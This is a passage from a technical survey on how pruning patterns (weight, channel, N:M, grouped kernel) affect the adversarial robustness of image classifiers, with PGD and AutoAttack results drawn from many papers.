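At 99% sparsity, pruning every layer at the same rate lowered accuracy by 8.9 points, while ranking weights by magnitude lowered it by only 2.0. At 99.9%, choosing the right weights mattered more. LAMP's rates raised the accuracy of Robust-ADMM's VGG16 from 37.54% to 46.39% at 99% sparsity, a gain of almost 8.9 points. These differences are as large as most of the gaps between weight and channel pruning, even though every network here is weight-pruned.

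Comparisons between patterns can therefore mislead if the layer rates also differ. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) studied how pruned networks cope with random noise and image corruptions. Its weight-pruning methods ranked all weights in the network together, while its two filter-pruning methods set a rate for each layer, one of them using the same rate for every layer. Any difference between the patterns in such a design could come from the rates.

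Wang and colleagues tested channel pruning and unstructured sparsity with both kinds of rate. Their global methods rank weights or channels across the whole network, so some layers lose more than others. The table lists robust accuracy under 100-step PGD, then clean accuracy, for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at a pruning rate of 90%.

| | Equal rate in every layer | Global ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Weights removed | 41.98 / 72.1 | 44.36 / 79.83 |
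| Filters or channels removed | 41.20 / 69.38 | 43.76 / 79.54 |

On VGG16, switching from equal layer rates to a global ranking added about 2.5 points of robust accuracy for either pattern, while switching from filters or channels to weights added less than one. The layer rates therefore mattered far more than the pattern, even though the structured networks probably had fewer weights, since their rate counts filters or channels. The comparison is imperfect because the global channel method ranks channels by the normalisation layer's scale factor, while the filter method ranks filters by their weights. Wang and colleagues also reported each network at the epoch with the highest sum of clean and robust accuracy, which inflates all the results.

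Pruning channels by global ranking can remove an entire layer if all its channels rank low, which disconnects the network. For this reason, Wang and colleagues had to limit the pruning rate and could not reach 90% channel pruning in ResNet18. Thin layers are vulnerable even before they disappear entirely. A DenseNet whose layers each add only 12 channels had 44.26% robust accuracy before pruning. Removing 60% by global ranking left 42.88% when pruning weights and 37.54% when pruning channels, so the loss from channel pruning was nearly five times as large.

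Poorly chosen layer pruning rates probably explain a good part of the robustness lost in experiments that prune every layer equally, but they cannot explain all of it. HARP learns the rates for both channel and weight pruning, yet weight pruning still leads in the AutoAttack benchmark by Piras and colleagues. A fuller test would tune the rates equally well for both methods and compare networks with the same number of weights. If the gap closed, the rates would have been the cause.

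### How much is due to optimisation

All of these explanations except early damage concern what a pruned network can represent or what it inherits. Training may also fail to find a good channel-pruned network even if one exists. The clearest evidence comes from networks of the same shape that differ only in how they were trained. With 70% of a ResNet-18's channels removed, Li and colleagues' Channel-Rep raised robust accuracy from 37.1% to 47.7%. Both pruned networks have the same number of channels, so neither capacity nor width can explain the 10.6-point difference. The masks may differ, because Channel-Rep changes which filters have the largest norms, but the number of available masks is the same.

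The benchmark's Twin-Rep reversal would fit this explanation too. At equal size, the lowest possible training loss for weight pruning cannot be higher than for filter pruning. If filter pruning really does produce the more robust model, weight pruning must have either failed to find a better solution or generalised worse to the test images. The reversal is doubtful, but the Channel-Rep comparison does not depend on it.

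The robustness of dense networks also depends on how they are trained. Wang and colleagues pruned a VGG16 to 10% of its weights, trained the small network adversarially, then copied its weights back into the full network and continued training. This raised the full network's robust accuracy from 44.68% to 47.54% without changing its final architecture, so ordinary adversarial training had evidently not reached the robustness the network was capable of.

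Sehwag and colleagues found a still larger effect when searching for weight masks. At 99% sparsity, HYDRA reached 41.7% robust accuracy when its scores started in proportion to the trained weights, but only 36.4% to 36.8% when they started at random, even though the permitted masks were the same. HYDRA's results for removing filters also look like a failure of training. Its VGG16 reached only 16.7%, while one that Wang and colleagues trained from random weights, with the same share of filters removed, reached 42.39%.

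In Li and colleagues' experiments, training methods such as Channel-Rep helped weight pruning much less than channel pruning. At 90% weight sparsity, the best method added only 1.1 points to robust accuracy, about a tenth of the gain for channel pruning. Equal gains would have left the gap between the two kinds of pruning unchanged, making optimisation a less important explanation for it. On ResNet-18, at least, most of the extra loss from removing channels came from training that failed to use the remaining channels.

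## Recovering robustness after channels are removed

Better training might recover much of the robustness lost in channel pruning. But one could also adversarially train a network of the same narrow shape from random weights, so pruning is worth the extra computation only if it gives a better result.

### Pruning against training from scratch

In 2019, Sehwag and colleagues compared the two using VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Before training the from-scratch networks, they randomly deleted the same share of filters from every layer. Each cell shows robust accuracy, then clean accuracy.

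| Filters removed | Trained from scratch | Pruned gradually |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.9 / 78.3 | 45.3 / 80.5 |
| 75% | 42.7 / 72.1 | 47.6 / 75.5 or 78.5 |
| 90% | 37.8 / 59.2 | 41.6 / 69.0 |

Two tables in the paper give different clean accuracies for the pruned network at 75%, but pruning is ahead with either figure. At 90%, pruning adds 3.8 points of robust accuracy and 9.8 points of clean accuracy. For networks with ordinary training, pruning adds only 4.2 points of clean accuracy at the same size.

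However, the scratch networks in the table may have been poorly trained. Wang and colleagues trained a VGG16 of the same shape from random weights and got 42.39% robust and about 74% clean accuracy, far better than the scratch network in the table and slightly better than the pruned one. Choosing the best epoch inflated their result, but almost certainly by less than 15 points of clean accuracy. The pruned networks in the table also had up to 200 epochs of fine-tuning after their original training, while the scratch networks had none.

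Ye and colleagues made the comparison fairer by doubling the training time of any network trained from scratch whose loss was still falling. The table shows their ResNet results on CIFAR-10, again under PGD at 8/255. Both pruned versions started at width 16.

| Final width | Trained from scratch | Pruned during training | Pruned afterwards, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 47.28 / 77.26 | 48.00 / 81.83 | 46.40 / 80.79 |
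| 4 | 44.99 / 77.35 | 47.19 / 78.85 | 46.17 / 78.59 |
| 2 | 42.45 / 71.16 | 42.86 / 71.80 | 42.14 / 69.47 |
| 1 | 34.40 / 57.16 | 37.99 / 64.17 | 36.18 / 60.26 |

Pruning during training gives higher robust accuracy than training from scratch at all four widths, but the gain is less than a point at two of them. Pruning a finished network and then retraining it is less reliable, and at widths 8 and 2 it gives lower robust accuracy than training from scratch.

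The starting network does not need to be very large. When Ye and colleagues pruned to width 1 during training, robust accuracy was between 37.8% and 38.0% whether they started at width 2, 4, 8 or 16. When they pruned after training, starting at width 2 gave the best robust accuracy, 38.05%, compared with 36.18% from width 16.

Pruning helps most when a small network fails to train at all. The smallest LeNet stayed at 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained from scratch, but reached 31% to 32% robust accuracy when pruned from a wider one. On MNIST, Ye and colleagues tried training the smallest network from scratch with seven ways of setting the initial weights and three optimisers. Of the 21 combinations, 19 did no better than guessing. One of the other two averaged 70.47% robust accuracy over ten runs, so a good initialisation can sometimes get a small network to train without pruning, though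 the pruned network still did much better.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does

Adversarial fine-tuning takes a lot of compute because every update requires an attack on the network. Fine-tuning on clean images would take much less, and Sehwag and colleagues tested whether it preserves the robustness of an adversarially trained network. The cells show robust accuracy, then clean accuracy.

| Network | Removed | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning |
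|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 50% of filters | 19.0 / 39.5 | 29.3 / 86.5 |
| VGG16 | 75% of weights | 28.4 / 63.2 | 32.9 / 85.9 |
| VGG16 | 90% of filters | 10.0 / 10.0 | 0.0 / 86.4 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-5 | 50% of filters | 10.0 / 14.7 | 4.2 / 89.8 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-5 | 75% of weights | 16.6 / 56.4 | 28.6 / 87.0 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-5 | 90% of filters | 10.0 / 10.0 | 0.0 / 87.6 |

After 90% of its filters are removed, VGG16 recovers to 86.4% clean accuracy, almost five points above the dense robust network, but its robust accuracy is zero. Testing only on clean images would miss this loss of robustness and suggest that the network had fully recovered.

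Weight pruning preserves more robustness than filter pruning. At about equal size, the Wide-ResNet has 4.2% robust accuracy after losing half its filters and 28.6% after losing 75% of its weights. The likely reason is that filter pruning does more damage to this network, so fine-tuning has to rebuild more of it, and training on clean images doesn't make the rebuilt parts robust.

Ordinary fine-tuning can be worse than none. In networks trained for verified robustness, removing half the filters left 46.5% verified accuracy, and ordinary fine-tuning then reduced it to 3.5%. Five epochs of ordinary training also cut the unpruned network's verified accuracy from 51% to 6.5%, so pruning did not cause the drop. Sehwag and colleagues found that the ordinary and robust losses pulled 52% of the weights in opposite directions. Unrelated losses would do this to about half the weights, so the ordinary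 loss seems to be unrelated to robustness rather than systematically opposed to it.

Perturbing only some of the images is a compromise that takes less compute. Bai and colleagues removed 64% of a ResNet-56's FLOPs and varied the share of adversarial examples in fine-tuning. Raising that share from zero to 20% increased accuracy under PGD from 44.25% to 66.81% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.35 points. However, their attack budget was just 2/255. With light adversarial fine-tuning, their pruned ResNet-18 kept 67% accuracy under single-step FGSM at 8/255 but only 21% under PGD.

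At a share of 100%, clean accuracy fell to 23.00%, while accuracy under PGD was 46.49%. Real robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. The network had probably learned to infer the label from the perturbation.

Barsbey and colleagues removed filters from an adversarially trained ResNet18 and fine-tuned it until its clean accuracy stopped improving. As they pruned more, robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy, even when they mixed adversarial examples into the fine-tuning. Sehwag and colleagues had better recovery, possibly because they fine-tuned on adversarial examples alone.

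### Module robustness sensitivity

Before fine-tuning begins, someone has to decide how many channels each layer loses. Bai and colleagues base this on module robustness sensitivity (MRS), which measures how much a small change to one layer's weights can raise the adversarial loss:

$$\mathrm{MRS}(l) = \max_{\|W'_l - W_l\|_2 \,\le\, \rho \|W_l\|_2} L_{\text{adv}}(W'_l) - L_{\text{adv}}(W_l)$$

$W_l$ contains the weights of layer $l$, and the other layers stay fixed. Bai and colleagues approximate the maximum by gradient ascent on a set of adversarial examples. They give $\rho = 8/255$ as an example, which allows the weights to change by about 3%.

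A layer with above-average sensitivity then loses fewer channels:

$$p_l = r - \Delta_l\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$$

Here $r$ is the target pruning rate and $\Delta_l$ is the layer's deviation from the mean sensitivity, divided by the largest deviation in the network. The method clips each rate to between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, then rescales the rates so that they average $r$. Suppose three layers have sensitivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, with a target of 50% and limits of 10% and 80%. The formula gives 97%, 73% and −20%, clipping gives 80%, 73% and 10%, and rescaling gives about 73%, 67% and 9%.

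In ResNet-18, deeper layers were generally the most sensitive, so they lose the fewest channels. But a 3% change may not reliably predict the effect of removing most of a layer. Bai and colleagues also start from an ordinarily trained network, so the scores come from a network with little robustness.

At its highest compression, the method with 90 epochs of TRADES fine-tuning reached 46.44% accuracy under AutoAttack on ResNet18 and 48.32% on VGG16. Bai and colleagues compare this with 44.30% and 42.14% for Twin-Rep in the benchmark by Piras and colleagues, but the networks may differ greatly in size. Bai and colleagues' networks have 84% and 89% fewer FLOPs, which would leave roughly 16% and 11% of the weights if all layers shrank evenly. Twin-Rep's networks keep only about 1% of their weights if the benchmark counts filters.

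The AutoAttack scores also look too high. Bai and colleagues report 10.96% for their ordinarily trained dense ResNet and 18.51% for MobileViT, but the ordinarily trained network on RobustBench scores 0.0% at the same nominal budget. Their attack may have been weaker than intended, perhaps because of a scaling error like the one in ANP-VS. Their results are therefore more useful for comparisons within the paper than against the benchmark.

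The effect of sensitivity-based rates was tested separately only with PGD and FGSM. In three of four CIFAR-10 comparisons, the rates added 0.6 to 1.9 points under PGD. The fourth shows a gain of 10.3 points, but its 10.78% baseline may be a copying error, because another table gives the same score for the network without adversarial fine-tuning. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gains were at most four points.

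### Does it matter which channels go?

Bai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning matters more than the pruning criterion, the rule that ranks channels within a layer. Ranking by magnitude, by a gradient-based Taylor score or by LAMP changed AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.8 points on ResNet and 2.2 on VGG. Even random ranking performed close to the others in their PGD tests. The fine-tuning objective had a much larger effect. With 74% of the ResNet's FLOPs removed, TRADES gave 51.95%, MART 40.47% and ordinary PGD training 30.45%.

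This experiment could hardly have favoured the criterion, because the dense network had no robustness for any ranking to preserve. HYDRA, by contrast, started from a robust VGG16 and gained 3.3 points by choosing filters better. The choice of training objective is also not always so important. Zhao and Wressnegger's dense ResNet18 networks trained with TRADES differed by only about four points under AutoAttack from those trained with ordinary PGD.

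The criterion also matters more when fine-tuning is short. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) removed channels from an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At 50% sparsity, increasing fine-tuning from 50 to 200 batches raised clean accuracy from 8.1% to 22.5% with magnitude ranking, and from 21.5% to 45.9% with a criterion called CAP-A. The gap between them grew from 13 points to 23. Two hundred batches is very little training compared with 90 epochs, so the difference might disappear with longer fine-tuning.

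### Pruning during adversarial training

Vemparala, Fasfous and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robust Model Compression using In-Train Pruning*, give each channel a trainable number that determines whether the network keeps it. A penalty lowers these numbers until the network meets its target number of operations. The selection of channels can change from epoch 20 to epoch 240, and the weights continue training until epoch 300. To save time, the method trains on single-step FGSM examples with random starting points.

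Their baseline uses reinforcement learning to search for good layer rates in a trained network, then fine-tunes the network adversarially for 30 epochs. The table shows networks pruned to a target of 30% of the original operations. Each cell shows robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, then clean accuracy.

| Network | Removed | Search, then fine-tuning | Pruning during training |
|---|---|---|---|
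| ResNet20 | Weights | 40.35 / 79.08 | 38.59 / 78.43 |
| ResNet20 | Channels | 33.89 / 66.97 | 34.33 / 72.88 |
| ResNet56 | Weights | 41.04 / 83.94 | 38.64 / 83.21 |
| ResNet56 | Channels | 36.95 / 74.75 | 36.89 / 83.40 |

For channel pruning, training and pruning together adds 5.9 and 8.7 points of clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy. The longer schedule may explain part of the gain in clean accuracy. The gap in robust accuracy between weight and channel pruning shrinks from 6.5 to 4.3 points on ResNet20 and from 4.1 to 1.8 on ResNet56, but almost entirely because weight pruning loses robust accuracy.

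Vemparala and colleagues also report a channel-pruned ResNet20 with 0.04 million weights that reached 39.31% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD and 70.73% clean accuracy. Robust-ADMM had reached 38.01% robust and 64.52% clean accuracy at that size, but from a ResNet18, which is shallower and wider. Vemparala and colleagues tested their networks with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, not with AutoAttack.

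Another choice is how often to prune. *Adaptive robust optimization method based on structured pruning and adversarial training* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) automatically adjusts the ratio of weight updates to mask updates. It starts with three candidate ratios and measures how much each improves validation accuracy per epoch. It usually uses the best ratio so far but sometimes tries one at random, and it periodically replaces the worst with a slight variation of the best. The baseline, FRFP, prunes at fixed intervals and removes the filters whose weights have the least estimated effect on the adversarial loss.

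The table shows their ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD at 8/255. The dense network had 49.50% robust and 80.34% clean accuracy.

| Sparsity | FRFP | Best ratio set by hand | Adaptive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.54 / 80.70 | 58.86 / 81.33 | 58.30 / 82.50 |
| 70% | 46.25 / 79.00 | 53.86 / 79.10 | 62.36 / 79.90 |
| 90% | 37.24 / 69.22 | 52.76 / 73.98 | 52.13 / 73.60 |

These gains are too large to accept without further testing. At 70% sparsity, the adaptive network is 12.9 points more robust than the dense one and 4.1 points more robust than the larger adaptive network at 50% sparsity. Cao and colleagues write that they made adversarial examples from test images and used them for pruning and adversarial training. If they mean this literally, the networks were trained on the same images used to test them.

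The adaptive ratio beat the best manual one only at 70% sparsity. On SVHN, the ResNet-18 pruned by FRFP was more robust than the one pruned with the adaptive ratio at both 50% and 70% sparsity. Cao and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on VGG-16, where their method kept robust accuracy above 40% at 90% sparsity, so the large gains on ResNet-18 have not been checked against that attack.

### Distillation from the dense robust network

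In addition to the correct labels, distillation uses the class probabilities of the dense robust network, the teacher, which show for example that a particular cat looks somewhat like a dog. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) traces the robust version to Goldblum and colleagues, who added adversarial examples to the distillation loss. A typical loss is

$$\alpha\, L_{\text{CE}} + (1-\alpha)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(Q_T(x)\,\|\,Q_S(x')\big)$$

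$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between the teacher's probabilities $Q_T$ on the original image $x$ and the pruned network's probabilities $Q_S$ on the perturbed image $x'$. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms.

Yadulla, Konda and colleagues (2025) combine this loss with channel pruning in *Lightweight Neural Networks for Adversarial Defense*. They discard training images that the teacher misclassifies, so that the pruned network does not copy the teacher's mistakes. To set each layer's pruning rate, they attach a classifier to the layer and compare its predictions with the network's final output. They prune more channels from layers whose predictions are already close to that output.

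They say the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how a network's outputs change during training, guides the rates, but their formula does not include it. Their method also prunes deep layers most, whereas Bai and colleagues protect them. Both groups report better robustness than their baselines, so either method's success is weak evidence for its theory of which layers matter.

Yadulla and colleagues report higher AutoAttack accuracy than three baselines at equal FLOPs on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The baselines rank channels by weight magnitude, by batch-normalisation scale (Slimming) or by how independent their feature maps are (CHIP). When every network is trained with TRADES, the difference can be attributed to pruning. In the distillation test, the baselines use a different method, RSLAD, so the gain could come from either the pruning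 or the filtered training images.

This would be rare evidence for robust channel pruning on full ImageNet, but the paper gives its results only as graphs of the best scores reached during training, and its abstract names CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 instead of the datasets used in the experiments. *AdaGAT* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) says distillation produces more robust small networks than training them without it, but tests it on WideResNet-34-10, a large unpruned network.

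Distillation does not guarantee recovery at high compression. PwoA also uses it, but was the least robust of the four methods in the AutoAttack benchmark at a structured pruning rate of 90%. A clearer test of distillation would be to prune one robust network, then fine-tune identical copies with and without the teacher for the same number of epochs.

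## N:M sparsity and other intermediate patterns

Better training recovers part of the robustness lost to channel pruning, but the pruning still removes whole channels. An N:M pattern removes individual weights instead, keeping at most N in each group of M. Tasou and colleagues call such patterns "a practical middle ground" between unstructured and structured pruning, referring to accuracy on unmodified inputs. The evidence on robust accuracy is mostly indirect.

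### Pruning a row of weights to 2:4

Mishra and colleagues train a dense network, prune it once and retrain it. The pruning step divides each row of weights into groups of four and keeps the two weights with the largest magnitudes in each group. The table shows two filters, each with one weight for each of eight input channels. Each group spans four input channels, and a slash separates the groups.

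| Version | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Total magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.9, −0.7, 0.6, 0.1 / 0.3, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.1, −0.1, 0.4 / 0.2, −0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 5.3 |
| 2:4, original order | 0.9, −0.7, 0, 0 / 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.4 / 0, −0.6, 0, 0.3 | 3.9 |
| 2:4, channels reordered | 0.9, −0.7, 0, 0 / 0.6, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0.4, 0 / 0, 0, −0.6, 0.3 | 4.3 |

In the original order, filter 1 loses its weight of 0.6 because its group contains two larger weights, while the second group keeps a weight of 0.2. The last row puts channels 1, 2, 4 and 7 in one group and channels 3, 5, 6 and 8 in the other. Both filters then keep their four largest weights, as they would if pruning could remove any half of the weights.

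All filters in a layer must use the same channel order, so a change that lets one filter keep more magnitude can make another keep less. Swapping only channels 3 and 6 would let filter 1 keep 0.4 more but make filter 2 keep 0.2 less. In a larger random matrix, Mishra and colleagues raised the total magnitude kept from 83.7 to 102.9 by reordering. The new order does not slow the network down or change its output, because the filters that produce the channels are reordered to match. In a ResNet, however, all the layers that read or write the same running sum must use the same order.

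There are 35 ways to split eight channels into two groups of four, and about 2.6 million ways to split 16 channels into four such groups. *Channel Permutations for N:M Sparsity* (Pool and Yu, 2021) therefore develops faster searches for a good order. *PermLLM* (2025) criticises such searches for judging an order by hand-designed importance scores, which do not reliably predict the pruning error, and instead learns the order by gradient descent.

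After pruning, Mishra and colleagues repeat the entire original training schedule with the mask fixed. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 had 76.1% clean accuracy before pruning and 76.2% after retraining, and VGG-16 had 74.0% and 74.1%. Networks designed to be small did worse, with MobileNet v2 falling from 71.55% to 69.56% and SqueezeNet v1.0 from 58.09% to 54.08%. Reordering the channels before pruning brought both back to their dense accuracy or slightly above it.

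The results for small networks may be the better guide to how robust networks behave, since those also have little spare capacity. The sparse networks had twice as much training as the dense ones, which may have helped them catch up. Repeating the whole schedule would take far more compute with adversarial training.

### Recomputing the mask during training

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Learning N:M Fine-grained Structured Sparse Neural Networks From Scratch*, avoid the separate dense training run. They keep a dense copy $w$ of the weights and let the mask change as that copy changes. Hu, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *S-STE*, describe each update in three steps:

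1. Prune the dense copy to get sparse weights, $\tilde w = w \odot m$, where the mask $m$ keeps the two largest magnitudes in each group of four.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient using only $\tilde w$.
3. Apply that gradient to all of $w$, including the weights that the mask removed.

The last step uses the same straight-through estimator as HYDRA. A removed weight can grow in the dense copy and return once it is among the two largest in its group.

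Hu and colleagues use a problem with two weights to show how this can fail. The loss is $(w_1 - w_2)^2$, the mask keeps only the larger weight, and the learning rate is 0.25. Starting at (0.2, 0.1), the sparse weights are (0.2, 0) and the gradient is (0.4, −0.4), so the dense copy moves to (0.1, 0.2). The mask now keeps the second weight instead, and the next update moves the copy back to (0.2, 0.1). The loss stays at 0.04, although it would be zero if both weights were zero. Without the mask, the first update would have reached zero loss.

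Zhou and colleagues reduce such switching by adding a decay that acts only on removed weights:

$$w \leftarrow w - h\big(\nabla_{\tilde w} L + \lambda\,(1-m)\odot w\big)$$

Here $h$ is the learning rate. A removed weight can now return only if it grows faster than the decay shrinks it. Hu and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on $\lambda$. Their alternative subtracts the third-largest magnitude in each group from the two largest, so (0.9, −0.7, 0.6, 0.1) becomes (0.3, −0.1, 0, 0). It then multiplies the layer by a fixed factor to compensate. If the 0.6 grows past the 0.7, the weight that drops out has already shrunk to almost zero, so the network does not change abruptly.

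Adversarial training would add a PGD attack to this loop. After pruning the dense copy, the training program would run the attack against the sparse network, keeping the mask fixed throughout. It would then compute the gradient on the perturbed images and apply it to the dense copy. The attack has to target the sparse network because that is the network used after training.

Switching masks could cause more trouble in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Each update lowers the loss on perturbations found for one mask, and a different mask may leave the network vulnerable to others. In transformers, Hu and colleagues report that about 6% of mask entries can keep changing at every update throughout training. Freezing the mask for a long final stage, as HYDRA and HARP do, would be a simple precaution.

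Those methods could also choose the mask. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) points out that magnitude pruning does not account for robustness. A 2:4 version of HYDRA would keep the two highest-scoring weights in each group of four instead of the highest-scoring weights in the layer. Robust-ADMM would need only a new projection. HARP could no longer learn a separate pruning rate for each layer, because 2:4 removes half of the weights in every layer it prunes.

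An ordinary 2:4 mask speeds up only part of this training. *Accelerated Sparse Neural Training* (Hubara, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) counts three matrix products per layer in an ordinary update: one to run the layer forward, one to pass the gradient back to its input, and one to compute the weight gradient. The backward product uses the transposed weight matrix, whose rows generally do not follow the 2:4 pattern.

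Seven-step PGD adds seven forward and seven backward products to the three in ordinary training, for a total of 17. A plain 2:4 mask can speed up the eight forward products. A transposable mask, which follows the 2:4 pattern along both rows and columns, could speed up 16 of the 17, compared with two of the three in ordinary training.

Requiring masks to be transposable can reduce clean accuracy. *Bi-directional Masks for Efficient N:M Sparse Training* (2023) reports that transposable masks severely reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. Hubara and colleagues compensate with larger groups. On CIFAR-100, their ResNet18 was about as accurate with a transposable 4:8 mask as with a plain 2:4 mask.

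### Channel removal as a special case of 2:4

Suppose channel pruning removes input channels 1 to 4 of a layer with eight. The first group of four then has no surviving weights and the second has four, which breaks the 2:4 rule. Reordering the channels so that each group contains two deleted and two surviving channels makes every filter follow the pattern. This works for any choice of half the input channels if the total number of input channels is a multiple of four.

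Any way of removing half the input channels is therefore also a 2:4 mask, so the lowest possible robust training loss with 2:4 sparsity is again no higher than with channel pruning.

The argument also gives a lower bound on the test accuracy a 2:4 network can reach. A network with half as many channels in every layer can be written as a 2:4 version of the full-width network, with zeros in place of the missing weights. Both compute the same function, so they have the same accuracy on clean images and under any attack. There is therefore a 2:4 network as robust as Ye and colleagues' half-width ResNet, although training might not find it.

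The argument does not apply to channel pruning that keeps the same number of weights, because neither kind of network is then a special case of the other. To keep half of its weights, the earlier 256-channel layer would keep 181 input and 181 output channels. Each surviving filter would then have weights for 181 input channels, but a 2:4 filter can have at most 128 nonzero weights at each kernel position. The argument also does not apply to networks of equal speed, because the half-width network needs only about a quarter of the dense network's operations.

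### What is known about robust N:M networks

As of December 2026, there appear to be no published robust accuracies under PGD or AutoAttack for adversarially trained 2:4 or other N:M networks. The benchmark by Piras and colleagues covers weight and filter pruning, and recent N:M methods such as *PermLLM* and *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) concern language models. *Silent Until Sparse* (2025) studies the security of 2:4 networks on CIFAR-10, but it considers a different threat, in which an attacker tampers with training to plant a backdoor that becomes active only after someone prunes the network to 2:4. That attack is still a good reason to test the sparse network itself and not its dense parent.

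The claim that 2:4 sparsity preserves robustness better than channel pruning therefore rests mainly on clean accuracy and on the nesting argument above. Hubara and colleagues add some support, though they tested only clean accuracy. They found that among ResNet18 networks with half their weights removed, those whose pattern allowed more masks were generally more accurate on CIFAR-100.

Results at higher sparsity provide another clue. If a layer keeps 10% of its weights at random positions, the chance that a group of four has more than two survivors is

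$$4 \times 0.1^3 \times 0.9 + 0.1^4 = 0.0037$$

If the mask were random, fewer than four groups in a thousand would break the 2:4 rule, and deleting about 1% of the surviving weights would fix them all. Real masks are not random, but reordering the channels could spread out many of the clusters of surviving weights.

Robust-ADMM's ResNet18 is a suitable case for 2:4 sparsity because the method prunes every layer equally. With 90% of its weights removed, the network lost only 0.7 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and a 2:4 version could keep five times as many weights.

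On CIFAR-10, 2:4 sparsity should lower robust accuracy by less than a point if training goes well. The same reasoning gives little reassurance on ImageNet, where the best weight-pruned network lost 6.2 points at 90% sparsity. A 2:4 network might lose far less, but these results do not show how much less.

### Beyond 50% sparsity

The 2:4 pattern always removes half of the weights, so a 2:4 experiment cannot show how the patterns compare at 90% sparsity. At 50% sparsity, good weight pruning hardly affects a robust CIFAR-10 network, so 2:4 is unlikely to do much worse. A 2:20 pattern would remove 90% of the weights, but NVIDIA's sparse tensor cores cannot run it directly.

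The V:N:M format of Castro and colleagues avoids this limit by removing whole columns from each block of rows before applying 2:4. For 64:2:20, it keeps the four most important of every 20 columns in a block of 64 rows, then keeps two of the remaining four weights in each row. The hardware receives an ordinary 2:4 matrix and a list of the columns to read.

Castro and colleagues measured speedups of about 4.5× at 80% sparsity and 8.5× at 90% on large language-model matrices, using blocks of 128 rows. The ideal values are 5× and 10×. Convolutional layers with small feature maps would probably gain less, as they do with 2:4.

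Taller blocks run faster but force more filters to share the same columns. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of answer accuracy, for a BERT language model on a question-answering test. The dense model scored 88.43.

| Pattern at 87.5% sparsity | F1 |
|---|---|
| Plain 2:16 | 87.73 |
| 2:16 in blocks of 64 rows | 86.50 |
| 2:16 in blocks of 128 rows | 85.01 |
| Vertical strips of eight weights | 86.90 |

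The three 2:16 results follow the order in which their masks nest. Any mask that works for 128 rows also works for 64, and any mask for 64 rows is a plain 2:16 mask. The strips scored higher than either block version, even though Castro and colleagues found that V:N:M preserved more of the total weight magnitude. Preserved magnitude is therefore an imperfect guide to accuracy, and there is no reason to expect it to predict robustness better.

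If a block covered every filter in the layer, the first step of V:N:M would remove whole columns. In Ye and colleagues' robust networks, column pruning fell between weight and filter pruning, so V:N:M may too. The order of the filters in such formats determines which of them share columns. *Toward Efficient Permutation for Hierarchical N:M Sparsity on GPUs* (2024) therefore reorders both input and output channels and keeps the order consistent between adjacent layers.

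For CPUs, *STen* (2023) repeats each N:M pattern across several groups so that the processor can handle them together, and it runs efficiently at 50% to 95% sparsity.

Sparsity can also vary within a layer. *TB-STC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) divides the weight matrix into 8 × 8 blocks. Each block keeps zero, one, two, four or eight weights in every group of eight, and the groups can run along either its rows or its columns. The method chooses these settings to match an unstructured mask as closely as possible. The table shows clean accuracy, and the ImageNet column appears to be top-5, since 89% is too high for a ResNet-18's top-1 accuracy.

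| Pattern | Weights removed | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | None | 95.04 | 89.08 |
| Unstructured | 75% | 94.93 | 88.15 |
| Variable blocks | 75% | 94.91 | 87.53 |
| Plain 4:8 | 50% | 94.32 | 86.37 |

Liu and colleagues' 4:8 networks kept twice as many weights as their other sparse networks but were less accurate. However, Mishra and colleagues lost no accuracy on similar networks with 2:4 sparsity, which is stricter, since every 2:4 mask is also a 4:8 mask. The difference may be due to training, because Liu and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, while Mishra and colleagues started from trained ones.

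Variable blocks could help robust networks in particular. On a robust VGG16, Wang and colleagues gained more from letting sparsity differ between layers than from switching between channel and weight pruning. A fixed 2:4 or 4:8 pattern forces every layer to have the same sparsity. However, the hardware that would speed up variable blocks exists only in simulation.

### Grouped kernel pruning

Grouped kernel pruning is coarser than N:M sparsity but needs no sparse hardware. In a layer with six filters and six input channels, for example, the method could divide the filters into three pairs and keep each pair's kernels for three of the six channels. One pair might keep channels 2, 4 and 6, while another keeps 3, 5 and 6. There are 8,000 ways to choose channels separately for each pair, compared with 20 ways to remove three input channels from the whole layer.

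The surviving kernels form a grouped convolution, a standard layer in which each set of filters takes its own channels as input. A channel that several sets use has to be copied or read more than once, so running time may fall by less than the amount of arithmetic.

*One Less Reason for Filter-Pruning* (Zhong, You and colleagues, 2023) uses this pattern in SR-GKP, a method meant to improve robustness without adversarial training. The paper starts from evidence that ordinary networks rely on fine, high-frequency detail in images, which an attacker can easily imitate. Pruning seems to have increased this reliance. On CIFAR-10 test images with the coarse content removed at a medium cutoff, an unpruned ResNet-56 classified 50.77% correctly, while three pruned versions classified between 55.47% and 57.49% correctly.

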